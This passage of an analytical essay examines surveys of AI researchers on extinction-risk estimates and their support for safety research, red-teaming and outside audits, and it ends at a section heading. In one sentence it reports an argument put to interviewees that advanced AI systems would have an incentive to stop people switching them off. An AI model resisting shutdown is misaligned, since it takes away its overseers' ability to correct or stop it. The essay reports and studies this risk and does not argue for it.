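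Neither response rate is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A higher rate also doesn't guarantee a more representative sample. The stronger argument for ESPAI is that it paid participants. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, so they had less to attract researchers who didn't care about the topic. They acknowledge that their respondents probably selected themselves to some extent.

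### Does 5% mean 5%?

Even a representative sample would be misleading if people's numbers didn't match their beliefs. Grace and colleagues describe an extreme case from a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues on forecasting existential risks. College graduates gave a median of 5% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. When the organisers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of about 750,000.

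The organisers changed the examples and the answer format together, so either could have caused the drop. It is also unclear which answer was closer to what people believed. The examples may have helped people express a tiny probability they already had in mind, or may have shifted their answers towards the numbers they had just read.

Grace doubts that ESPAI has this problem. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. If 5% means almost nothing, it's also hard to say what the many answers of 10% or 50% mean. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. AI researchers also have more training in handling numbers than the general public.

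Karger's graduates gave 5% in one format and a tiny number in the other, which weakens her argument about whole numbers. People may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Her point about the higher answers is more convincing, because it would be odd for the same survey to contain many sincere answers of 20% and hardly any of 5%.

Grace concedes that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She correctly says that this doesn't change the median and barely changes the mean. But those answers are a big part of the low group, so it matters a great deal to anyone studying that group.

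#### Forecasters and AI experts

Karger and colleagues also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, in which 88 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for AI experts was 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%. The superforecasters have better records on short-term questions, but the experts know more about AI, and nobody can yet check which group is right about 2100. Some of the gap may also be due to who took part, since 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

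Both medians count as low estimates, although the experts' is about eight times higher. Some people hold far lower estimates even after long discussion, so very small estimates are not always caused by a prompt about lightning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned experts put it at 20%.

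#### What misstated estimates do to the low group

Some misstated estimates would put researchers in the wrong group. A researcher who believes the chance of catastrophe is one in a million but writes 5% counts as having a higher estimate. If many researchers are misplaced this way, the two groups will look more alike in a cross-tabulation than they are. Suppose 50% of researchers with truly low estimates want more safety research, compared with 90% of everyone else. If a fifth of the people in each recorded group belong in the other, the table will show 58% and 82%, and the gap will shrink from 40 points to 24. Nearly equal support in the two groups would therefore be weaker evidence that researchers ignore the probability when they answer.

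Other errors leave people in the right group but hide large differences between them. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million might enter 1%, the same as a colleague who really means 1%. The colleague thinks the risk is 10,000 times greater, so has a much stronger reason to support precautions. Splitting the low group into 0%, below 1%, and 1% or more would help only if people's answers were accurate on that scale. A future survey could test whether they are by giving half its respondents the lightning example and the "1 in X" format.

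### How old are the answers?

The 2023 answers are now more than three years old. In October 2025, AI Impacts described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon". They were still missing in March 2026, when the creator of a Manifold prediction market about that round's median, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), said the market's deadline would move to allow for the delay. AI Impacts does not appear to have published the results by December 2026.

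Expert expectations have since shifted. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts who answered both in summer 2025 and in April or May 2026 raised their average rating from 7.86 to 8.06. The share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

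Forecasts about particular abilities go out of date even faster. In the same wave, experts predicted the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

It isn't certain that estimates of catastrophe have risen as well. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI respondents brought forward the date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, while their median for "extremely bad" outcomes stayed at 5%. But LEAP's experts do link speed to danger. In May and June 2026 they estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the medians from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks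 from AI* (2026):

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The typical expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe this century is below 5% in the slow scenario and well above 5% in the rapid one. A low estimate may therefore partly reflect an expectation that AI will progress slowly, and researchers who have stopped expecting slow progress since 2023 may no longer give low estimates.

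These figures can't simply replace ESPAI's, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is more likely than extinction and LEAP's experts include many people who don't publish AI research. According to titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, respondents probably misread the wording of one long LEAP question about AI progress, and the organisers corrected their description of it but maintained that their main findings held.

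*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used an even lower threshold for catastrophe: a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough. The 272 experts surveyed gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Someone could agree with all 18 of those estimates and still think extinction very unlikely.

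No 2025 or 2026 survey of researchers appears to have published answers to both of ESPAI's questions, on the chance of extinction and the priority of safety research. LEAP's report on catastrophic risk includes no question about the priority of safety research. Adding one would be especially useful because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so the answers could show whether those who raise their risk estimates also start to want more safety research.

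## Which harms do they have in mind?

In surveys, AI researchers usually name misinformation, malicious or careless use, lost jobs and other harms well short of extinction as their biggest worries. These worries could explain why researchers who think catastrophe unlikely want more safety research, but those who think it more likely seem to have much the same worries. Nobody appears to have published a table showing whether the researchers most worried about these harms are also the ones who want more safety research.

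### Concern about eleven scenarios

In 2023, ESPAI respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues give exact figures for six of them. The last column below shows the minimum for people with low estimates, calculated from the totals in the same way as the 29% minimum for safety research.

| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern | Minimum among people below 5% |
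|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 67% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 50% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 36% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 36% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 31% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% | 0% |

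So most researchers who think extinction unlikely do see another serious danger in AI.

More than 30% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about each of the other five scenarios. In one of these, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. This scenario ranked seventh of the eleven by the share of respondents who chose "extreme", just behind biased AI systems.

These ratings show only roughly what respondents fear. As Grace and colleagues point out, a respondent might call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The thirty-year limit also lowers the rating of any danger that a respondent expects later. Respondents could rate all eleven scenarios "extreme", so the ratings don't show which harm they would most like researchers to work on.

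Some of the harms on the list are also extreme. An engineered virus could kill hundreds of millions of people without wiping out humanity. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could therefore still want safety research to prevent such a catastrophe.

Another ESPAI question summarized Stuart Russell's argument about badly set goals, and 54% of those who read it called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But 58% of the whole sample gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, so in principle everyone who rated the problem that highly could have come from outside the low group.

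The anonymised answers could give exact figures in place of these minimums. Linking the scenarios to support for safety research may be harder, because that requires people who answered both questions. The two questions have 1,345 and 1,329 answers, which together come close to the size of the whole sample, so the organisers may have given each person only one of them. If they instead chose the two groups independently, about 660 people answered both.

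### What one thing worries them most?

In their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 respondents in the final dataset, 3,718 wrote something.

The team first tried software that finds topics automatically, but it was unhelpful, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher went through a tenth of them and came up with 65 categories. After discussion, the team revised the list and applied it to all the answers, ending up with 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

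| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Nearly a quarter of the answers were about people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or uncritically. One respondent in the malicious-use category wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but feared what people would do with much less intelligent systems. The other-harms explanation describes researchers like this one.

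The 3.4% depends partly on how the team divided the categories. "Alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" were all separate. One answer under "safety" was that AGI is approaching and we are not ready for it, and ESPAI's extinction question explicitly includes permanent disempowerment. Adding these four categories brings the total to 12% of answers, if no answer fell into more than one category. That is still a small minority, but it is larger than the share for malicious use. The team does not report how often two people sorting the same answer would have agreed.

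About half of respondents (51%) thought AGI inevitable, but most of them were more worried about something other than existential risk or alignment. Only 5% of them named either, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. The second group was much more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%).

#### Why a greatest worry is not a probability

Two researchers who both put extinction at 4% might name different harms. One might write "extinction" because she thinks nothing else matters as much, while the other writes "misinformation" because she has watched fake videos spread during an election in her own country. Only the first would count towards the 3.4%. A third researcher might put extinction at 20% but be counted under "malicious use", because he expects it to come from terrorists using AI to design a virus.

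The question records only each researcher's top worry, so it would miss a second worry that was nearly as strong. Which worry comes top depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might happen and whether the researcher has already seen it.

The two surveys together show that the harm a researcher names is a poor guide to their estimate. Suppose O'Donovan's respondents had estimates similar to those in ESPAI, with 58% of them at 5% or above, and everyone who named existential risk was in that 58%. Then about 94% of the people at 5% or above named something else. With the broader 12%, the figure is about 79%. Naming an everyday harm is therefore normal for researchers whether their estimates are below 5% or not, so it can't by itself explain why those below 5% support safety research.

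It also matters whether safety research would help with the harm someone names. Work on making AI systems easier to interpret could address worries about "black boxes" (3.8% of answers), and work on detecting generated video could address worries about misinformation. It is less clear what safety research can do about unemployment, hype or the power of a few large companies. ESPAI's definition of safety research includes policy research on the public benefits of AI, so respondents worried about jobs could have had that in mind. But some of them may want new laws or a different tax system and see little use in more research.

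### Adding bias to the definition

ESPAI came closer to testing whether everyday harms affect support. In a wording experiment, it included work on bias as a fifth example of safety research for half of the respondents.

Grace and colleagues compared the average answers of the two halves with a Welch t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. The difference was about half as large as its uncertainty (t(1327) = −0.58, p = .564). If the extra example had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this big 56% of the time.

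The difference was about 0.03 of a step on the five-step scale from "much less" to "much more", with a 95% margin of error of about 0.11 of a step. The sample was therefore large enough to rule out an average shift of more than about 0.14 of a step in either direction, which is what would happen if one respondent in seven moved by one step.

This counts against the idea that many researchers who care about fairness held back their support because they thought "safety" meant only science fiction. If many had, telling them that work on bias counts as safety research should have moved them towards "more".

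The experiment provides much less evidence about why the other respondents wanted more safety research. The four original examples were already broad, so people in both halves could think of everyday harms. Both halves also saw the example about long-term existential risks. Someone who wanted protection from misinformation had no reason to change their answer when bias appeared on the list. Bias was also a fairly weak choice of everyday harm, since respondents in both surveys were more worried about false information. The new example may even have attracted some people and put off about as many others.

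A more revealing experiment would show one group a definition covering only research on extinction, and another group a definition covering only research on harms like bias and misinformation. If people who think catastrophe unlikely supported the second much more than the first, that would be good evidence that concern about everyday harms explains their support.

### High risks and high benefits

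Most researchers don't oppose AI, even if they worry about misinformation or misuse. In O'Donovan's survey, 87% said the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9% said the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. If 70% of O'Donovan's respondents wanted more safety research, as in ESPAI, at least 61% wanted it but didn't think the risks outweigh the benefits.

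So the other 9% can't account for much of the support. But the 87% combines people who think AI is clearly good with people who think it could go either way. The question was about the balance of risks and benefits, so someone who sees both as small could give the same answer as someone who sees both as large.

For *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Luye Bao, then a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, surveyed US-based scientists who had published AI-related papers between 2010 and 2020. Bao contacted them in March and April 2022; 2,352 (8%) responded, and the analysis used 2,199 of the responses. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects, from "not at all likely" to "certain". The benefits in the analysis were a stronger economy, better health, greater national security and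 help against terrorism. The risks were worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and lost jobs.

Extinction was not on the list. A scientist who puts it at exactly zero could still see AI as very risky on this measure.

Bao then sorted the scientists into five groups using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, thought both the risks and the benefits were likely, and Bao calls them "ambivalent". The table shows how strongly each group agreed with two other statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

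| Group | Share | Advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks | Existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks, high benefits) | 41% | 2.29 | 2.19 |
| Supportive (low risks, high benefits) | 23% | 2.70 | 2.60 |
| Sceptical (high risks, low benefits) | 21% | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| Ambiguous (medium on both) | 9% | 2.35 | 2.38 |
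| Indifferent (low to medium on both) | 6% | 2.38 | 2.47 |

All five groups averaged below the midpoint of 3 on both statements. Even the scientists who saw high benefits and low risks tended to reject putting speed ahead of protection. A tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content can't explain this, because it would have raised the averages.

Scientists who thought the everyday risks more likely also cared more about protection. The sceptical group scored nearly a full step lower than the supportive group on the first statement. This is the best evidence here for the other-harms explanation, which predicts that people who worry more about inequality, lost liberties and lost jobs will want more protection.

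This evidence is still indirect. The statements were about speed and regulation, so the results may not apply to safety research. And since Bao didn't ask about extinction, the scientists who worried most about inequality may also have thought extinction most likely. The sample was also broader than ESPAI's, since about half of the respondents worked in computer or information science and many of the others applied AI in engineering or medicine.

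The size of the ambivalent group seems reliable. O'Donovan and colleagues report that a later analysis of the survey, published by Bao and two colleagues in 2025, again put 41% of scientists in that group. But the sceptical group shrank from 21% to under 10%, while the ambiguous group grew from 9% to 29%. The classification of scientists with middling views evidently depends on how the analysts define the groups.

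People can more easily see both large benefits and large risks in AI if they judge each use separately. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) offers some evidence that experts do this. Academic AI experts and members of the public rated the risks and benefits of many possible AI developments, and the experts' ratings varied more from one development to another. A researcher who thinks this way could easily put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and still think that AI-assisted fraud needs urgent attention.

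### What researchers said in interviews

Surveys show what researchers worry about, but rarely why they think extinction unlikely. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers about this in February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates spoke to 97 of them. Of these, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended.

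In a talk about the early interview results, Gates (2022) lists the risks of AI that interviewees named when asked: unfairness, bias, loss of privacy, surveillance, manipulation, military uses, and misuse by companies and governments. Most of these also appeared in O'Donovan's survey two years later.

Gates then gave the interviewees two arguments for extinction risk. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Interviewees were split on both. Seventeen said that misuse was a bigger problem than AI systems with the wrong goals, and eleven said that advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. These numbers probably understate how common these views were, because they count only people who brought the subject up.

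Some of the objections relied on safety work being done. Interviewees said that developers would test their systems and fix any problems before release, that humans or other AI systems would keep watch, or that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. People who reason this way may put extinction at 1% because they assume this work will be done, and would give a higher number if they thought it wouldn't be. Their support for safety research is then consistent with their low estimate, even if they don't have misinformation or bias in mind.

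The same belief can also make someone less supportive. A researcher who is confident that companies and governments are already handling the problem well enough could reasonably answer in a survey that safety research should get "about the same" priority as now.

The interviews also give a reason to be careful with the word "safety." About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only about 39% had heard of AI alignment, the part of the field most concerned with extinction. Many researchers in 2022 therefore knew the first term but not the second, and they may have associated safety with robots that don't hit people or image classifiers that don't fail in the rain. ESPAI's definition and examples would have corrected this for anyone who read them closely, but a respondent hurrying through a fifteen-minute survey could easily have had the more familiar meaning in mind.

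## Do they also support testing, red-teaming and outside audits?

Researchers who think catastrophe unlikely probably support testing and outside audits, but no published survey appears to show this directly. Specialists in AI safety and governance back these practices almost unanimously. AI experts in the United States, who are mostly optimistic about the technology, worry more about too little regulation than too much. But the published results of surveys about particular tests and audits don't include how likely the same respondents thought extinction was.

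Researchers who support more safety research may not support testing and audits. Research brings them grants and jobs, while testing and audits are duties for the companies that build AI, so an academic could want the grants without caring about the duties. She could also want more research because she thinks today's tests are too crude to be worth requiring. Someone else might see little need for a bigger safety field but still want an outsider to check a chatbot before millions of people use it.

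An academic gives up very little by endorsing an audit of another organisation's model. People who work at AI companies would bear most of the burden of such audits, so their answers are especially informative.

### What specialists said in 2023

The most detailed evidence about particular practices is now more than three years old. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 51 people, run from 26 April to 8 May 2023. The survey was sent to 92 people, so its response rate was 55%, far higher than ESPAI's.

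About half of the respondents (25) worked at "AGI labs", the team's term for companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, that are trying to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Most of the rest worked at universities, think tanks or non-profit organisations. The team picked people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance. Those who agreed to be named include Stuart Russell, whose argument about badly set goals appears in ESPAI, and a researcher from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

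Respondents saw up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, such as "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional. Respondents could answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or say they didn't know. The table shows the results for four testing practices, followed by the five statements with the lowest average agreement.

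| AGI labs should... | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| assess the risks of powerful models before deployment | 92% | 6% | 0% |
| test models for dangerous capabilities | 86% | 12% | 0% |
| commission third-party audits before deployment | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| commission external red teams before deployment | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| notify appropriate state actors before deployment | 25% | 47% | 10% |
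| notify people a model will harm before deploying it | 22% | 33% | 6% |
| let researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 18% | 41% | 15% |
| not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 22% | 35% | 16% |
| notify other labs before deployment | 11% | 32% | 13% |

Each of the first four statements had the agreement of 50 of the 51 respondents, so at least 47 agreed with all four. Even the least popular statement had about three times as many supporters as opponents. Its support was low mainly because 29% neither agreed nor disagreed and 16% didn't know.

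Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording helped produce this much agreement. They did not specify how thorough an audit should be, what should happen to a model that fails, or whether labs should begin now or only as they get close to AGI. Two people could "strongly agree" with audits while one imagines a week of tests and the other an auditor who can block a release.

A general tendency to agree with survey statements may also have raised support, since all 50 statements recommended a practice. But that tendency can't explain why agreement ranged from 98% for audits to 42% for notifying other labs, so respondents evidently distinguished between the practices.

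Although most of the unpopular statements involve telling or showing outsiders something before a release, they have no obvious theme. Their limits on a company's freedom don't seem to explain the lower support, because 92% of respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which would limit a company more than most other practices.

#### Did people at the companies agree?

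People at AGI labs were slightly more supportive than other respondents. Their average across all statements was 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for people at think tanks and non-profits and 1.16 for academics. This counts against the idea that specialists only support practices that burden someone else.

This evidence is weak, though. Schuett and colleagues call the differences statistically significant, but their test compares individual ratings, so it counts someone who rated 50 statements as 50 people. With only 25 lab employees and about half as many academics, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

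Lab employees were also less keen on some of the stronger measures, though none of the differences given here was statistically significant. They averaged 1.36 on pausing development, compared with 1.91 for both other groups, and 0.55 on notifying state actors, compared with 1.45 for academics. They were keener than academics on letting researchers from rival labs scrutinise models, averaging 1.22 compared with 0.33.

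#### Were any of them sceptics?

The survey can't show which respondents think extinction unlikely, because apart from the ratings, the team asked only about gender, place of work and any practices missing from the list.

The missing link between respondents' risk estimates and their answers matters less, however, when nearly everyone agrees. Only one of the 51 respondents withheld support for audits, so at most one person with a low estimate did. If ten respondents had low estimates, for example, at least nine of them supported audits. It is not known how many respondents, if any, had low estimates.

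Probably few of the 51 were sceptics. People rarely specialise in the dangers of AGI if they think those dangers negligible, and the safety researchers in Field's later survey firmly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated. Any sceptics were also unusual, because they had built careers around a risk they thought small. Their opinions are a poor guide to those of a computer vision researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and seldom thinks about it.

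#### No direct successor

When the survey ran, the leading labs already assessed risks before deployment and used red teams, and OpenAI had asked an outside group to check GPT-4 for risky abilities before release. Third-party audits were less established. OpenAI had announced plans to commission them, but Schuett and colleagues found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Specialists who have since seen more of these audits may now think better or worse of them.

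Nobody appears to have repeated the survey in 2025 or 2026. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to assess 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, so their results show what to study, not what developers must do. Saeri and colleagues asked experts in 2026 which risks deserve priority. A survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, covered broad priorities for AI design.

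### Do experts on other harms want audits too?

The closest thing to a successor came a year after the original, and it included experts on harms that have nothing to do with AGI. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 people in five fields:

- AI safety (29 people)
- discrimination and bias (14)
- democratic processes (13)
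- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (12)
- critical infrastructure, such as power and communications networks (8)

Respondents rated 27 measures that developers of large general-purpose models could take. They said how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful bias. Extinction and loss of control were not separate categories, so respondents could rate a measure highly without believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

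The study reports the ratings only for all 76 people together, but the totals set a minimum for support among the 47 who were not AI safety experts, as ESPAI's totals do for people with low estimates. The last column below shows this minimum, which assumes that all 29 safety experts agreed.

| Measure | Agreed it would be effective (range across the four risks) | Minimum among the other 47 experts |
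|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 51–85% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% | 51–77% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% | 38–79% |
| Outside assessment of a company's own tests, including red-teaming | 63–83% | 40–72% |

Most experts outside AI safety thought audits would effectively reduce at least one of the four risks, and at least half thought risk assessments would effectively reduce each of the four.

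Uuk and colleagues warn that the percentages, which show how many respondents agreed a measure would work, are not endorsements. They asked respondents to imagine every measure as a legal duty that companies carried out properly under a capable regulator, and they left out costs. An expert could think audits would catch dangerous models and still oppose them as too expensive.

A second question asked respondents to choose the ten of 27 measures that would work best in combination, so they could not approve them all. If they had chosen at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the lists. Third-party audits appeared in almost two-thirds, more than any other measure. Even if every safety expert chose audits, roughly 20 of the other 47 respondents (about 43%) must have done so too. Uuk and colleagues charted these choices by field and describe the consensus on audits as particularly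 strong across the groups.

Some experts explained their reservations in written comments. Several doubted that a company could assess its own model fairly when it had an interest in releasing it. Others pointed out that auditors have no standard methods, and that an audit may miss biases and harms that develop slowly. Someone with these doubts might give audits a low rating and still think AI very dangerous, so a low rating for a practice doesn't show that an expert thinks extinction unlikely.

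An expert's field isn't a strong sign of how likely they think extinction is, either. Someone who studies biased hiring software may be more likely than a safety researcher to think it improbable, but could also put it at 10%. Uuk and colleagues found that support for audits extends beyond AI safety specialists. Those supporters may well include people with low estimates, but the survey reports no extinction estimates, so we can't tell how many.

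The sample also leaned towards people likely to favour oversight. Of the 303 experts invited, 25% responded, but only about 12% of those in industry did. Six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, so the survey provides very little evidence about whether the people who would have to submit to audits consider them effective.

### Optimistic experts and regulation

A much larger survey reached experts with no particular connection to safety. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of 5,410 US adults. The experts were US-based authors and presenters at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024, and they answered between 14 August and 31 October 2024. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical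 research, so this group is broader than ESPAI's.

The pollsters asked respondents whether, thinking about "the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States", they were more concerned that the government would "go too far regulating its use" or "not go far enough regulating its use", and varied the order of the two options. They also asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" over the next 20 years. The table combines the full results from Pew Research Center (2025) with the headline figures on optimism.

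| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Major harm to humans is extremely or very likely | 20% | 35% |
| Major harm to humans is somewhat likely | 30% | 32% |
| Major harm to humans is not too likely or not at all likely | 46% | 18% |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
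| Government will go too far | 28% | 21% |
| Not sure about regulation | 16% | 21% |

Experts were far more optimistic than the public and much less likely to expect major harm, but nearly the same share of both groups worried about weak regulation. If people wanted regulation mainly because they expected major harm, the experts should have wanted considerably less of it. A tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain the result, because the question didn't offer a statement to agree with.

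The experts' and the public's answers are a little less alike than they look, because more of the public had no opinion. Among those who chose a side, 67% of experts and 73% of the public thought the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. The two groups also differ in education, income and much else, any of which could affect their views on regulation.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), AI experts and registered US voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. The experts considered existential risks less likely than the voters did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reviews earlier surveys, reports that both groups still favoured regulating AI.

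#### What the regulation question leaves out

The Pew question is about regulating the use of AI. A rule against letting software reject job applicants would count as regulation, even if nobody tested the underlying model. An expert who wants rules for employers and hospitals might see no point in audits of AI developers.

It also measures worry about the government, which depends on what each respondent expected the government to do. Someone who wanted very light regulation but expected none would have answered "not go far enough". The fieldwork ended just before the US presidential election of November 2024, and those expectations may have changed considerably since.

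Distrust of companies could lead researchers to want outside checks even if they don't fear extinction. In another Pew question, 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports that the figure was 60% among experts at universities and 39% among those at private companies. A researcher who doesn't trust a company's account of its own product has grounds for wanting an audit even if she thinks the worst that could happen is a leak of medical records. But 53% of the experts also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so some of them may have wanted rules without expecting them to work.

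#### How much do the optimists' answers show?

Of every 100 experts, 56 expected AI's impact to be positive and 56 worried that regulation would not go far enough, so at least 12 of the optimists (21%) must have had that worry. Of the 76 who expected to benefit personally, at least 32 (42%) must have had it too.

However, nearly half of ESPAI's optimists did not have low extinction estimates. An expert can expect AI to be good for the country and still think there is a one-in-ten chance that it ends in disaster.

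The question about major harm is more relevant, but its wording is very broad. "Major harm to humans" could mean extinction, mass unemployment or a series of fatal accidents with driverless cars, so someone who called it "somewhat likely" could still have put the chance of extinction at zero. Those who answered "not too likely" probably did think the chance of extinction was low, although "not too likely" could also mean 10%.

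The totals show almost nothing about how the 46% who thought major harm not too likely or not at all likely viewed regulation. Out of every 100 respondents, at least 2 of these 46 worried that it would not go far enough. All 28 who feared too much regulation could be among the 46, making up 61% of the group, or all 46 could have wanted the government to do more.

Pew asked all 1,013 experts both questions, so it could cross-tabulate their answers, but it does not appear to have published the result.

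### Which surveys can identify people with low estimates?

Answering this question requires an extinction estimate and an opinion about a particular practice from the same person, and none of the surveys above has published that pairing. The table's last column shows whether each survey can identify respondents with low estimates.

| Survey | What it covers | Question about catastrophe | Identifies low estimates? |
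|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | Safety research | Probability of extinction | Yes |
| Schuett and colleagues | 50 practices for AGI labs | None | No |
| Uuk and colleagues | 27 measures for developers | None reported | No |
| Pew Research Center | Government regulation | Likelihood of "major harm to humans" | No |
| Field | Safety work in general | Whether catastrophic risks are overstated | Only roughly |

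The survey of experts and voters on 18 scenarios may be an exception, since its experts rated the likelihood of existential risks. But comparing group averages can't show whether the experts who thought those risks least likely also favoured regulation.

Field comes closest to showing how scepticism relates to support for precaution. He reports that the more worried of his two clusters of respondents also gave higher priority to caution around deployment, which suggests that support for testing weakens as scepticism grows. But none of the nine statements his respondents rated was about deployment, tests or audits, so he could only have inferred their views on these from other answers, such as how soon they wanted AGI.

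Almost all respondents to O'Donovan's survey agreed that it is important for regulators to consider how AI affects different groups, so almost every sceptic in the sample must have agreed too. This is weak evidence that sceptics support mandatory testing, because a researcher can want regulators to consider these effects without wanting them to make any company run a test.

Using ESPAI's estimates doesn't fill the gap either. If Pew's experts had the same mix of estimates as ESPAI's respondents, 58% of them would be at 5% or above. That group could include all of the 56% who worried about weak regulation, so possibly nobody with a lower estimate shared the worry. Support for a practice would have to exceed 58% to show that anyone with an estimate below 5% supported it.

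Support for audits among AI researchers in general may well be higher than that, but nobody seems to have asked a large sample of them. One extra question in ESPAI would be enough to find out. If 85% of respondents said that developers should commission outside audits, at least 64% of those with low estimates of the risk must have agreed. If 98% said so, the share Schuett and colleagues found among specialists, the minimum would be 95%. The individual answers would show the exact share.

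## Can a low estimate justify strong safety measures?

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely can still have good reason to support strong safety measures, as long as the measures work and don't cost too much. As with insurance, a measure is worth its cost if

probability of the harm × share of the risk the measure removes × size of the loss > cost of the measure

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units and has a 1% chance of happening. A measure that halves the chance is worth up to 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 units. If the chance is one in a million, the same measure is worth up to 0.0005 units, a ten-thousandth as much.

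### Testing a model before release

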